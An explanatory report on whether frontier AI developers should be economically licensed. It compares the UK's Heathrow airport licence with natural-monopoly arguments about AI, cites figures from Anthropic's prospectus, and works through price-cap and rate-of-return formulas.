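# Economic licensing of frontier AI training: should regulators control price, or quality and safety?

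## What is economic licensing, and why is it proposed for frontier AI training?

Economic licensing requires a company in a concentrated market to get a government's permission to do business, on conditions about price, service quality, access or conduct. Governments apply it to airports, power networks and other businesses that customers cannot easily avoid. Since 2023, researchers have asked whether it should extend to frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, and to frontier developers, the companies able to train them. A regulator would have to decide whether the licence should limit the price of using a model, set standards for how well the model works and how much harm it may do, or do both. Decisions about price and standards affect each other.

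### Why few companies train frontier models

To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of text, images and other data through specialised chips, adjusting the system's internal settings until they yield useful output. The developer pays for this before the model earns anything, and the cost is the same whether the model has ten users or a billion. Serving the model, which means running it to answer requests, costs little per answer.

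In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) break the cost of training into computing power, data, talent and other costs, including energy. They cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and a report that Microsoft spent $1.2 billion on the supercomputer that trained and ran OpenAI's models. Because these figures date from 2023, they are a better guide to the structure of the costs than to their current size. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to one customer's needs, costs far less than the original training, partly because the customer often provides the data.

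If training a model costs F and each unit of service costs c, a developer selling Q units has an average cost of F/Q + c, which falls as Q grows. Suppose, for illustration, that training costs $1 billion, each unit of service costs $1, and customers want a billion units. One developer can supply them all for $2 billion, or $2 a unit. Two developers that each train a model and split the customers spend a total of $3 billion, or $3 a unit, because they pay for training twice. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it at a lower total cost than two or more firms could.

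The arithmetic leaves out the possible benefits of competition. Two developers may build different models that suit different customers, and rivalry may push both to improve faster than a single supplier would. Vipra and Korinek see a strong pull towards concentration, but they accept that the market may grow large enough to support several producers.

New entrants also face barriers other than money. Chips are scarce, large technology companies hold much of the proprietary data, and the engineers who know how to build frontier systems mostly work for the existing leaders. Developers that once published their methods now keep them secret. Vipra and Korinek thought the cost of computing was too low to deter newcomers for long from matching the performance that models had already reached. They saw the serious barrier as the one to building larger and more capable models, so they expected a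 handful of leaders with intense competition behind them. Part of that competition comes from fast followers, developers that match a frontier model some months later at much lower cost. How much they constrain the leaders is an empirical question.

### Two reasons to regulate

Market power is a firm's ability to keep price above, or quality below, the competitive level for a lasting period. A firm with few rivals may charge more and provide worse service because dissatisfied customers have nowhere better to go. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller have little reason to consider it. A textbook example is factory smoke drifting over a neighbour's garden.

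The two problems correspond roughly to quality and safety, and they call for different treatment. Quality covers the features that a buyer values and may pay for, such as accuracy, reliability and privacy. A company whose coding assistant keeps producing broken software will notice, complain and perhaps switch suppliers, so competition gives the developer a reason to fix it. Safety is protection from harm, including harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients are not the developer's customers, so they cannot put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere.

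Quality and safety sometimes overlap. A model that gives a doctor bad advice fails on both, and buyers cannot always see how a developer handles their private data. Still, a lack of competition weakens developers' incentive to provide quality, and adding rivals could fix that. The incentive to protect outsiders may be weak however many developers there are.

### The licence at Heathrow

The UK regulates Heathrow, London's largest airport, through an economic licence. The *Civil Aviation Act* (2012) bars the operator of a "dominant" part of a dominant airport from charging for airport services without a licence, so this kind of economic licence is permission to collect money from airlines.

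The Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation regulator, decides who needs one. Its test, as the Civil Aviation Authority's *Airport market power assessment* sets it out, has three parts, and the authority may license an operator only if all of them hold:

- **Market power.** The operator has, or is likely to acquire, substantial market power.
- **Competition law.** Competition law does not give enough protection against the risk that the operator will abuse that power.
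- **Benefits and costs.** For users of air transport, the benefits of regulating the operator through a licence are likely to outweigh the adverse effects.

Even a large airport operator with market power can stay unlicensed if ordinary competition law deals with the risk well enough, or if regulation would do users more harm than good. The authority began assessing Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted in May 2011 and published its main findings in January 2014. Heathrow and Gatwick met the test, but Stansted did not. The inquiry took more than two and a half years, even though the airports' runways and customers stayed where they were. The AI market could look quite different by the time a regulator finished applying the same test to developers.

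An existing airport operator may keep charging after a finding of dominance while the authority considers its licence, according to the government's explanatory notes to the *Civil Aviation Act 2012*. The finding applies to the airport area rather than the company, so a buyer of the airport inherits it. That makes sense for an airport because its site is fixed, but frontier AI has no fixed site to which a finding could attach. A developer can also fall behind the frontier without any change of ownership.

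Once the authority licenses an operator, it must impose a price control wherever it considers one necessary or expedient to deal with the risk of abuse, and the control must have an end date. Heathrow's is a price cap: a ceiling set for some years, under which the firm keeps what it saves on costs. Heathrow's original licence, as the Civil Aviation Authority described it, cut the airport's revenue per passenger by 1.5% a year after inflation. For the period from 2027 to 2031, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Economic regulation of Heathrow Airport* (2026) gives the calculation, which in simplified form is:

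maximum charge per passenger = (operating costs + depreciation + return on assets − other revenue) ÷ forecast passengers

"Other revenue" includes income from shops and car parks, which lowers what airlines have to pay. Every term is a forecast, and the parties disagree about the forecasts. Even for Heathrow, which has decades of accounts, the two sides began about £8 apart: the airport asked for an average of about £33 per passenger and the airlines proposed about £25, both in 2024 prices. In March, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Aviation regulator publishes Initial Proposals for Heathrow H8 price cap* (2026) announced the regulator's opening range of £27.20 to £30.50.

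The licence also covers service quality, because an operator that cannot raise its price may be tempted to spend less on the service. Heathrow pays rebates to airlines when it misses certain standards and earns bonuses of up to 1.44% of airport charges when it beats them. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Economic regulation of Heathrow airport* (2025) raised the passenger survey score that the airport's wi-fi must reach from 4.05 to 4.10 out of 5. It also set a target of 30 minutes for aircraft to get from the terminal to the runway. As a general rule, financial incentives apply to what the operator directly controls. Missing the wi-fi target can therefore cost Heathrow money, whereas missing the taxiing target can harm only its reputation, because airlines and others share responsibility for the result.

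These payments feed back into the price. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Economic Regulation of Heathrow Airport Limited* (2026) proposed a temporary cap of £28.398 per passenger for 2027, about six pence of which came from quality bonuses that Heathrow had earned in 2025. Because the same formula covers price and quality, the regulator has to settle them together.

### A separate permission for safety

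Heathrow also needs an aerodrome certificate, which covers safety and which the same authority issues under a different regulation. The operator must show, among other things, that the aerodrome has no features that make it unsafe. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Apply for an UK aerodrome certificate* asks for an operating manual and evidence to justify any departure from the standard requirements, and allows time for a site inspection. The certificate has no expiry date, but the authority can vary, suspend or revoke it.

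An airport needs an aerodrome certificate whether or not it has market power. The Civil Aviation Authority's *UK certificated aerodromes* lists 41 airports, including Heathrow, the airport on the small Scottish island of Tiree, and Stansted, which did not meet the market power test. The certificate is a safety licence, which permits a dangerous activity on conditions that limit harm, regardless of how much competition there is. Passengers would be unlikely to accept a lower standard of runway maintenance at Stansted because its airlines could fly from another airport.

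The economic licence also protects a narrower group of people. The explanatory notes to the *Civil Aviation Act 2012* state that the ultimate aim of economic regulation is, as far as possible, "to replicate the outcomes of a competitive market". The authority's main duty is to users of air transport, as users of airport services. The notes state that this duty does not let the authority consider the same people's interests as local residents. The authority deals with aircraft noise indirectly, because it must have regard to the operator's need to take reasonable measures against environmental harm and may allow the cost of those measures in the price.

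An AI regulator that copied Heathrow's economic licence and succeeded completely would produce the prices and service of a competitive market. That would not by itself protect the hospital patients in the earlier example, because a competitive market doesn't automatically protect them either. Protecting outsiders would need its own legal basis, even if the government wrote the economic and protective conditions into a single document and gave both to a single agency.

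### The proposal for AI

The suggestion that frontier AI might need such a licence comes from Vipra and Korinek, whose paper the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published in September 2023. They argued that competition authorities should keep the market open to new entrants, chiefly by policing mergers, exclusive deals and predatory pricing. Since concentration might persist anyway, they thought that regulators might come to treat the leading providers as public utilities. Regulators might then need mandatory codes of conduct "or even licenses to operate foundation model businesses", conditional on rules about safety, prices and service quality. (A foundation model is a large model that users can adapt to many tasks; frontier models are the most capable of them.)

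Vipra and Korinek raised economic licensing as a possibility once models became important enough, and they left its design open. Their list of quality conditions includes reliability, privacy, independent audits, the ability to switch between providers, and safety. Listing safety with the other conditions makes a licence easier to draft but obscures the difference between poor service to customers and harm to third parties. They also wanted developers to serve similar customers on similar terms, as electricity companies must. They were less favourable towards price regulation, warning that a regulator may not know a developer's true costs and that those costs change quickly.

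Their licence would be a licence to run a business. A licence to train goes further, because it takes effect before there is a product to sell or a price to control. Heathrow's economic licence is no precedent for this, because it applies only when the operator charges someone. The case for controlling training has to rest mostly on safety, because someone could steal a finished model, or the developer could lose control of it, before any customer paid for it.

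As of December 2026, the United States does not require a licence to train frontier models, but there are several competing proposals. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) describes a bill that would require government authorisation to develop advanced models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) covers a plan to charter AI companies much as the government charters national banks. The developer Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft relies on testing, reporting and outside evaluators, and lets the government block a model only by going to court.

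Choosing a bill means choosing what a licence should control, and there are three options to test. The first is to control price and access, on the view that the main danger of a concentrated market is that developers will overcharge customers or shut some of them out. The second is to set minimum standards for quality and safety and leave developers to set their own prices, on the view that poor service and harm to outsiders are worse dangers than high prices, or at least ones that a regulator can do more about. The third is to control neither for now. Its supporters can point out that a lead in AI may not last, that competition law already exists, and that a regulator acting too early could protect the companies it meant to restrain. The authority chose this option for Stansted's charges, but the case for it in frontier AI depends first on how much market power developers have.

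## Is the market for training frontier models concentrated enough to need an economic regulator?

Whether a market with few sellers needs an economic regulator depends largely on cost. If one developer can serve every customer more cheaply than two can, a rival duplicates expensive work and may not survive, which leaves customers exposed to high prices. Customers may already be protected enough if a second developer can catch up cheaply.

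### When one firm is cheaper than two

A market is a natural monopoly if costs are subadditive at the quantity that customers want. With C(q) as the cost of producing q units, this means that, however two firms divide the output:

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

If training a model costs F and serving each unit of output costs c, then one developer's total cost of supplying q units is C(q) = F + cq. A second developer adds another F to the industry's total cost, whatever its market share.

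Suppose training costs $5 billion, serving costs $2 a unit and customers want 5 billion units. One developer can supply them for $15 billion, or $3 a unit. Two developers that each train a model spend $20 billion, or $4 a unit. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Who supplies the market | Units | Total cost | Cost per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One developer | 5 billion | $15 billion | $3.00 |
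| Two developers, each spending $5 billion on training | 5 billion | $20 billion | $4.00 |
| A leader, and a follower that matches it for $0.5 billion | 5 billion | $15.5 billion | $3.10 |
| One developer | 50 billion | $105 billion | $2.10 |
| Two developers, each spending $5 billion on training | 50 billion | $110 billion | $2.20 |

With this cost function, supply by a single firm is always cheapest, even in the larger market, where a second training run adds only ten cents a unit. A regulator who used only the inequality would find natural monopolies throughout the software industry. The size of the training bill relative to the market is a better guide because it determines how much duplication wastes.

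A follower that spends less on training can also profit at prices too low for the leader to recover its own training costs. If each sells 2.5 billion units, the leader's average cost is $4 and the follower's is $2.20, so this happens at any price in between. The leader therefore has to earn back most of its $5 billion before the follower arrives. If annual demand is 5 billion units, the follower needs six months, and competition then pushes the price down to the cost of serving, the leader has to charge about $4 during those six months to break even. That is twice the cost of serving, and it would look like monopoly pricing to anyone who ignored the cost of training.

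Differences between products also matter. Suppose half the customers would prefer a second model. Spending another $5 billion to train it is worthwhile if they value the better fit at more than $2 a unit, or at more than 20 cents if a follower can train it for $0.5 billion. One firm could train both models, but it would do so more cheaply than two firms only if the models shared some costs, such as data or research. Economists call such savings economies of scope. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations*, a blog post on natural monopoly theory, explains that economies of scale are not enough to establish a natural monopoly, partly for this reason, and that an analyst also has to ask whether a rival could enter at a profit. In the example with the cheap follower, a rival could do so even though one firm is still the cheapest supplier.

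### The case for natural monopoly

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made the natural monopoly argument for machine learning in general in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). Goldstein and Salib (2026) summarise it in two parts in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. First, training is expensive and answering a query is cheap, so the average cost of a query keeps falling as queries accumulate. Second, the first application on the market collects data from its users before any competitor can, uses the data to improve, and so attracts more users. The second part concerns quality rather than cost, but both parts imply that one supplier would serve the market better than two.

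In 2023, Vipra and Korinek reached a similar conclusion, but only about the most capable models. They cited the cost of training, the savings from adapting one model to many uses, and the advantages of moving first.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, examined the supply chain from chips through cloud computing and models to applications. They found that a booming market in applications depended on a few large suppliers. Amazon alone had more than 30% of the cloud market, and one projection put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 90%. At the model layer, they argued that the capital needed for training might leave room for only a few foundation models of each kind, and that building more might waste money and electricity. They also rejected the common advice to wait until the technology settles down, arguing that the industry's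 basic structure is stable enough to regulate even though applications change quickly.

That last claim has held up better for chips and cloud computing than for models, and the answer depends heavily on how an analyst defines the market. In a RAND study, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) set out general criteria for a natural monopoly, adapted them to the way developers produce foundation models, and applied them to the then-current market for pre-trained foundation models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The market has many sellers if it includes models that are six months behind the best, but it may have only one if it is limited to the best model available today.

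### What changed by late 2024

In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek described GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 developers whose models outperformed the original GPT-4. Several of those models were free to download.

They took the count from a leaderboard on which users judge which of two models has answered better. It converts these judgements into ratings like those of chess players. If model A's rating is Δ points higher than model B's, the chance that a user prefers A's answer is:

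P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, which gave it a 55.3% chance of winning a comparison between them. To most customers the two were close substitutes. xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three within 17 months. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing each unit of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra noted that prices seemed barely to cover the cost of serving the models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit.

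Korinek and Vipra still saw a danger that the market would become concentrated. Developers that charge only what it costs to run their models never recover the cost of training them, so some eventually have to drop out. Korinek and Vipra compared this to the early years of digital platforms, when many companies lost money for years in the hope of being among the few survivors. Spending on computing power for frontier systems had been roughly tripling every year, so unless the market grew, it could support fewer and fewer developers. The market was growing, but they did not know whether it would keep pace. They suspected that some smaller companies had already decided they could not compete. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection alongside a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with other small developers.

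They also described a mechanism that earlier platforms lacked, in which a developer with better internal models can use them to speed up its own research and build still better models. If the gains are large enough, the leader's advantage keeps growing and no competitor catches up.

### Goldstein and Salib's rebuttal

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argue that frontier AI is not a monopoly and probably will not become one. They first point to the recent market, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each had a plausible claim to the best model within two or three years. During 2025 OpenAI cut its price per million tokens of input from $10 for its o3 model to $1.25 for GPT-5, which was more capable. (A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word.) Two start-ups also overtook Google, which in 2017 had looked like the obvious future monopolist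 because it had the money, the computers and the key invention.

Their main argument about the future is that fast followers can match a frontier model six months later for a fraction of what the leader spent, partly because better techniques keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. They cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that training costs halve every eight months. They point out that the railways would not have been an especially harmful monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast.

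The other reason is that performance rises very slowly with computing power, so a developer can save a great deal of money by giving up a little performance. Suppose a model's prediction error is proportional to K^(−0.05), where K is the computing power used to train it. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have only about 12% more error.

Goldstein and Salib's chief example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In late 2024 it reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Critics objected that the $5 million excluded the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 leaves out similar costs, and that anyone can repeat DeepSeek's work for about the same sum now that the research exists.

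The DeepSeek example supports the claim that imitation is cheap, but not that it takes only six months, since DeepSeek's model came out about 21 months after GPT-4. If costs halve every eight months, repeating a $5 billion training run would cost about $3 billion after six months and $0.5 billion after about 27 months. A follower that wants to release a model within six months at a tenth of the cost therefore has to find other savings, which it can do by accepting a somewhat weaker model, copying published methods, or training on answers from the leader's model.

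Developers call the last method distillation. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that these customers probably include other AI developers training on Claude's responses. Anthropic has been trying to limit the practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). If it succeeds, or if developers keep their best models for internal use, following the leading developers will take longer and cost more.

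Followers also need chips. Of the three that Goldstein and Salib name, one is Meta and the other two, DeepSeek and Qwen, are Chinese, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Korinek and Vipra reported that China had responded with a $47.5 billion state fund and a rapid expansion of its own chip industry, but still had trouble closing the technological gap. A Western regulator that relies on followers to hold prices down therefore depends partly on trade officials, who may well want the Chinese ones to fall further behind.

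An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, helps only the customers who can make do with it, even if it comes out soon after the leader's. Goldstein and Salib accept that a leader can charge monopoly prices for tasks that no open-weight model can do. They expect the range of such tasks to be narrow and the period short, but even a narrow range may be worth a lot of money. A company that uses a model to summarise emails can switch to last year's model and hardly notice, whereas a drug company or a bank's security team may pay a lot for a small improvement.

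Goldstein and Salib make a stronger case about user data. They argue that since late 2024, developers have made most of their progress through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many hard problems with easily checked answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Progress depends on engineers who can design good problems and virtual environments, and records of customers' conversations contribute little. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models began flattering people. Korinek and Vipra had already accepted that user data was not the main source of improvement.

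This weakens Narechania's data argument but does not make entry cheap, because reinforcement learning needs skilled engineers and a lot of computing power. It also does not affect the research loop, in which a developer uses its AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic told investors that this was its core plan and that it would lose to rivals if the plan failed, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If the plan works, a developer's advantage may lie in models that it uses but does not sell, which a regulator watching prices would miss.

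The rebuttal's last structural point is that the products differ. Some people find Claude's manner less irritating than ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at mathematics and another at code, so customers may keep paying for several. This makes a single supplier less likely, but it also lets each supplier raise its price somewhat, because customers who prefer one model will not all leave over a small increase.

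Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone for now, even if it turned out to be a natural monopoly, and they oppose price regulation in particular. They think a few months of high profits reward the developer that advances the frontier, and that followers then compete those profits away.

### How many developers are at the frontier?

The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) gives the broadest recent figures. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers offering language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period.

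The OECD also tracks the "AI economic frontier", the best-performing models available at each price. The number of developers with a model on it rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically stays there for only a few months. Both facts are good evidence of competition for customers. But not all eight developers can necessarily train the most capable models, since a cheap, middling model also reaches this frontier if nothing better is available at its price. Goldstein and Salib count roughly four companies at the top, and the OECD describes the market as highly oligopolistic.

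Falling prices per token can also be misleading. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more tokens per task than chatbots. The OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI may rise even as the price per token falls.

There has been much less turnover further up the supply chain. The OECD puts the three largest cloud providers' share of the world market at 74% in 2023, and Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the chips most developers use for AI, at 90%. Goldstein and Salib agree that these markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. An economic licence for frontier developers would therefore regulate the customers of the more concentrated industries.

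### What Anthropic's accounts add

Outsiders had to guess at a frontier developer's costs until late 2026, when Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock market flotation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company had $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. That left 85% of revenue, up from 12% a year earlier. After marketing and payments to partners, 66% was left. The outlet estimates that training, research and internal use took at least another $5.93 billion of computing power.

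These numbers complicate the arguments on both sides. Goldstein and Salib had argued that training costs are small compared with the cost of serving users. Their example was OpenAI, with perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5 and about $5 billion to serve its users. Anthropic, however, spent at least $2.50 on training, research and internal use for every dollar it spent on serving. Some of that money pays for future models, so it is not the cost of training any single model. But a rival that had to match the whole research programme would have to duplicate the larger share of this spending.

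The margin also shows that prices are no longer close to the cost of serving, as they seemed to be in 2024. An 85% margin could reflect market power, but it has at least two other possible explanations. The margin has to cover training costs, as the $4 price did in the earlier example, and after all its costs Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. Computing power was also scarce. The company said customers wanted more than it could supply, and in a shortage even a competitive seller can charge well above cost. A regulator would have to work out how much of the margin remained after allowing for training costs and the shortage.

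The evidence is mixed on whether the market is outgrowing the cost of staying at the frontier, the race that Korinek and Vipra described. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on computing not quite quadrupled, so computing fell from 201% of revenue to 55% (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). In the third quarter it rose again, to about 59%, partly because the company had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at higher prices. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit in the previous one. OpenAI was further from covering its costs, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to reported accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

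Both companies are betting that the market will keep growing. Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases by the later version of its prospectus, mostly for computing power, with about half due by the end of 2030. It had roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Under many of the contracts, it must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

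Commitments on this scale make entry harder, because Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and a newcomer has to wait behind earlier buyers. A follower may be able to train a model for $0.5 billion, but in the earlier example it also needs $5 billion worth of serving capacity to supply half the market. The commitments could also start a price war. If demand disappoints, a developer that has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them will accept almost any price, because idle chips earn nothing. Customers would benefit until the weaker developers failed, which is the shake-out that Korinek and Vipra feared.

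The owners of the computing power are in a stronger position. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell Claude and offer competing models. Close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft. These companies could weaken a developer by raising its costs or favouring their own models, and a licence that controlled only the developer's prices would not stop them.

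### Applying the airport test

The UK's three-part test for airports covers market power, the adequacy of competition law, and whether the benefits of a licence outweigh its costs. Applying it to frontier AI requires defining a market, and there are two candidates. One is selling customers access to a finished model. The other is the ability to train a model, which a developer needs before it has anything to sell. Narechania and Sitaraman separate the two in their account of the model layer, because a developer that has trained a model can still choose whether to sell access, give the model away or keep it.

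The evidence of market power is too weak to justify regulating access. Quality-adjusted prices have fallen steeply, leaders have changed often, and customers with ordinary needs have many suppliers. A developer may have real power over customers who need the very best model, but the test requires substantial and lasting power, and a lead of a few months does not meet it. The four leading developers might hold power as a group, but proving this would require evidence that they had stopped competing with one another, and their prices and spending suggest that they have not.

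Competition law can deal with some of the likely abuses, including takeovers and exclusive contracts. In October 2024, for example, OpenAI asked its investors not to back its rivals, and competition authorities already investigate arrangements of that kind. Narechania and Sitaraman object that such cases come too late, and Korinek and Vipra would give authorities stronger powers to block acquisitions in advance. Both arguments support quicker competition law more than a licence. The third part of the test is even harder to meet. An inquiry as slow as the one into the London airports would last through several generations of AI models, and customers have had large price cuts without a regulator.

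The ability to train is more concentrated, but the test is poorly suited to it. Developers train models for themselves, so there is no price to compare with a competitive one and no customer to overcharge. They exercise market power later, when they sell access to the models or refuse to. A licence to train would also raise the cost of entry, and entry currently protects customers. If the purpose is economic, it would be better to intervene in the markets for chips and cloud capacity, because newcomers have to buy both from a few companies that may also be their competitors.

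The case for licensing access would become much stronger if one developer kept its lead for two years, or if margins stayed near 85% after new data centres had ended the shortage of computing power. A regulator could watch for both without issuing licences if it could require developers to report their costs, their margins and the capabilities of their unreleased models.

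## What would controlling the price of frontier AI involve, and would it work?

Even if a developer kept its lead long enough to need a price control, a regulator would still have to write a specific price limit into the licence. The limit could apply only to selling access, because training has no price. Heathrow's regulator can set a charge per passenger because a passenger is much the same from one year to the next. Frontier developers replace their products every few months, which makes it harder to choose both the unit to price and the formula for the limit.

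### What the regulator would measure

Developers already charge businesses by volume. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, describe two fees: one for fine-tuning a model, typically based on the amount of data, and one for running it, usually based on how much text goes in and comes out. A cap per million tokens would fit these bills, and an auditor could check it. But customers care about finished work, and models differ in how many tokens they need. If a customer keeps trying until the model succeeds, then on average:

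cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose model A costs $2 per million tokens, uses a million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. A finished task then costs $4 on average. Model B costs $5 per million tokens but uses only 600,000 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, so a finished task costs $3.33. A cap of $4 per million tokens would prohibit model B's price, even though model B completes tasks for less. Model A's developer could still earn more by making the model use more tokens.

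A regulator can easily cap the price of a monthly subscription, but the developer can then give subscribers fewer requests, so the regulator has to set the allowance as well. A price per finished task comes closest to what customers value. It could work for narrow jobs such as transcribing a recording, where both sides can tell whether the job is done. For research or legal advice, the regulator would have to define success, and tasks of the same type can differ enormously in difficulty.

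A price cap per token is probably the most practical option, with the regulator checking it against a fixed basket of tasks rerun on every new model. Developers would learn the tasks and tune their models to them, so the regulator would have to keep changing them.

### Rate-of-return regulation

*Basic Forms of Regulation*, from the Regulation Body of Knowledge, an online guide to utility regulation, lists four main ways to control a firm's overall price level: rate-of-return regulation, price caps, revenue caps and yardsticks. Rate-of-return regulation uses much the same formula as Heathrow's cap, adding operating costs, depreciation and a return on capital, then dividing by units sold. But the price closely follows the firm's actual costs rather than forecasts made years ahead.

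The developer in the earlier example supplies 5 billion units for $15 billion. Suppose it has $9 billion of operating costs and owns $20 billion of chips and data centres that last five years. Depreciation is then $4 billion a year, a 10% return is $2 billion, and the price is $3 a unit.

Suppose investors would have accepted a return of 8%. The developer then gains from owning more capital, whether or not anyone needs it. If it buys another $10 billion of chips, depreciation rises by $2 billion, the allowed return rises by $1 billion, and the price goes up to $3.60. Customers pay $3 billion more a year, and shareholders earn $200 million more than they would have accepted. Economists call this the Averch-Johnson effect. According to Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Section II. Incentive regulation* (2013), this kind of regulation can also lead firms to inflate their costs or to invest too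 little. A firm has reason to invest too little when its allowed return is below what investors demand.

If a frontier developer overinvested the way an electricity company does when it builds an oversized power station, it would have spare chips that it could use to train its next model. Rate-of-return regulation would therefore reward developers, at their customers' expense, for building the capacity for larger training runs, even if the government was worried about the safety of those runs.

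The size of the effect depends on who owns the chips. Developers rent much of their computing power, and rent is an operating cost that earns no return. They would have a reason to buy what they now rent, unless the regulator counted long leases as capital.

Regulators usually respond by auditing a firm's spending or by waiting longer between price reviews. An auditor can estimate whether a town needs another reservoir, but would find it much harder to judge whether a developer needed a particular training run, because even leading experts disagree about which lines of research will pay off, as Goldstein and Salib point out.

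### Price caps

A price cap breaks the link between what a firm spends and what it may charge. Cowan (2002), in *Price-cap regulation*, traces the British version to 1982, when a competition inquiry recommended it for the monopoly supplier of contraceptive sheaths. The best-known version came soon afterwards, for British Telecom. The telephone company's prices could rise each year by inflation minus an efficiency factor, X, which the government initially set at 3%:

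next year's cap = this year's price × (1 + inflation − X)

With a starting price of $3, inflation of 3% and an efficiency factor of 20%, the cap is $3 × 0.83 = $2.49. The developer keeps whatever it saves until the next review, which gives it a strong reason to cut costs. An efficiency factor of 20% would be severe for a telephone company, but for a frontier developer it could be far too lenient or far too strict:

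| What happens next year | Average cost | Profit or loss per unit | Total on 5 billion units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost falls by 60% | $1.20 | $1.29 profit | $6.45 billion profit |
| The next training run costs $15 billion, and serving still costs $2 a unit | $5.00 | $2.51 loss | $12.55 billion loss |

Both outcomes are plausible, because matching an existing model has quickly become cheaper while developers spend more and more on new ones. In the cheaper case, the cap does little for customers, since any real competition would already have pushed the price below $2.49. In the more expensive case, a developer that expected the cap to hold would not start the training run.

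The cap therefore has to adjust when the model changes. British regulators typically review caps every four or five years and American ones about every two. More frequent reviews would help the cap keep up, but they would weaken the firm's incentive to cut costs. Cowan warns that very short gaps between reviews would make a cap resemble rate-of-return regulation, because the firm would lose its savings almost as soon as it made them.

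The usual formula for capping the prices of a firm with several products also leaves out new products. British Telecom had to keep the average of its prices, weighted by the previous year's sales, under the cap. A new AI model had no sales the previous year, so its weight is zero. A developer could cut the price of its old model from $3 to $2.49, launch a better one at $6 and still comply. The regulator could assign the new model a starting price, but then it would have to decide how much the improvement was worth.

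Another option is to let the price follow costs part of the way. Cowan writes the price as a + b × cost. A pure cap has b = 0, and pure rate-of-return regulation has a = 0 and b = 1. In his model the best value is:

b = (1 − α) × (highest possible cost − expected cost) × φ

α is how much the regulator values a dollar of profit compared with a dollar for customers, and φ is how quickly further savings become harder for managers to find. The costs in the brackets are those before any savings. Suppose they could be from $1 to $3, with an average of $2, the regulator cares only about customers (α = 0), and φ is 0.5. Then b is 0.5, and the price should change by 50 cents for every dollar change in cost. The best policy moves further from a pure cap as costs become less certain. Few industries have costs as uncertain as those of frontier AI.

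If a regulator caps the price of a product but not of its inputs, the seller can go bankrupt. In 2000 and 2001, California's electricity distributors had to buy power in an uncapped wholesale market and sell it at a capped retail price. When the wholesale price rose above the retail price, they quickly went bankrupt. An AI developer whose prices were capped would run the same risk if it rented chips during a shortage.

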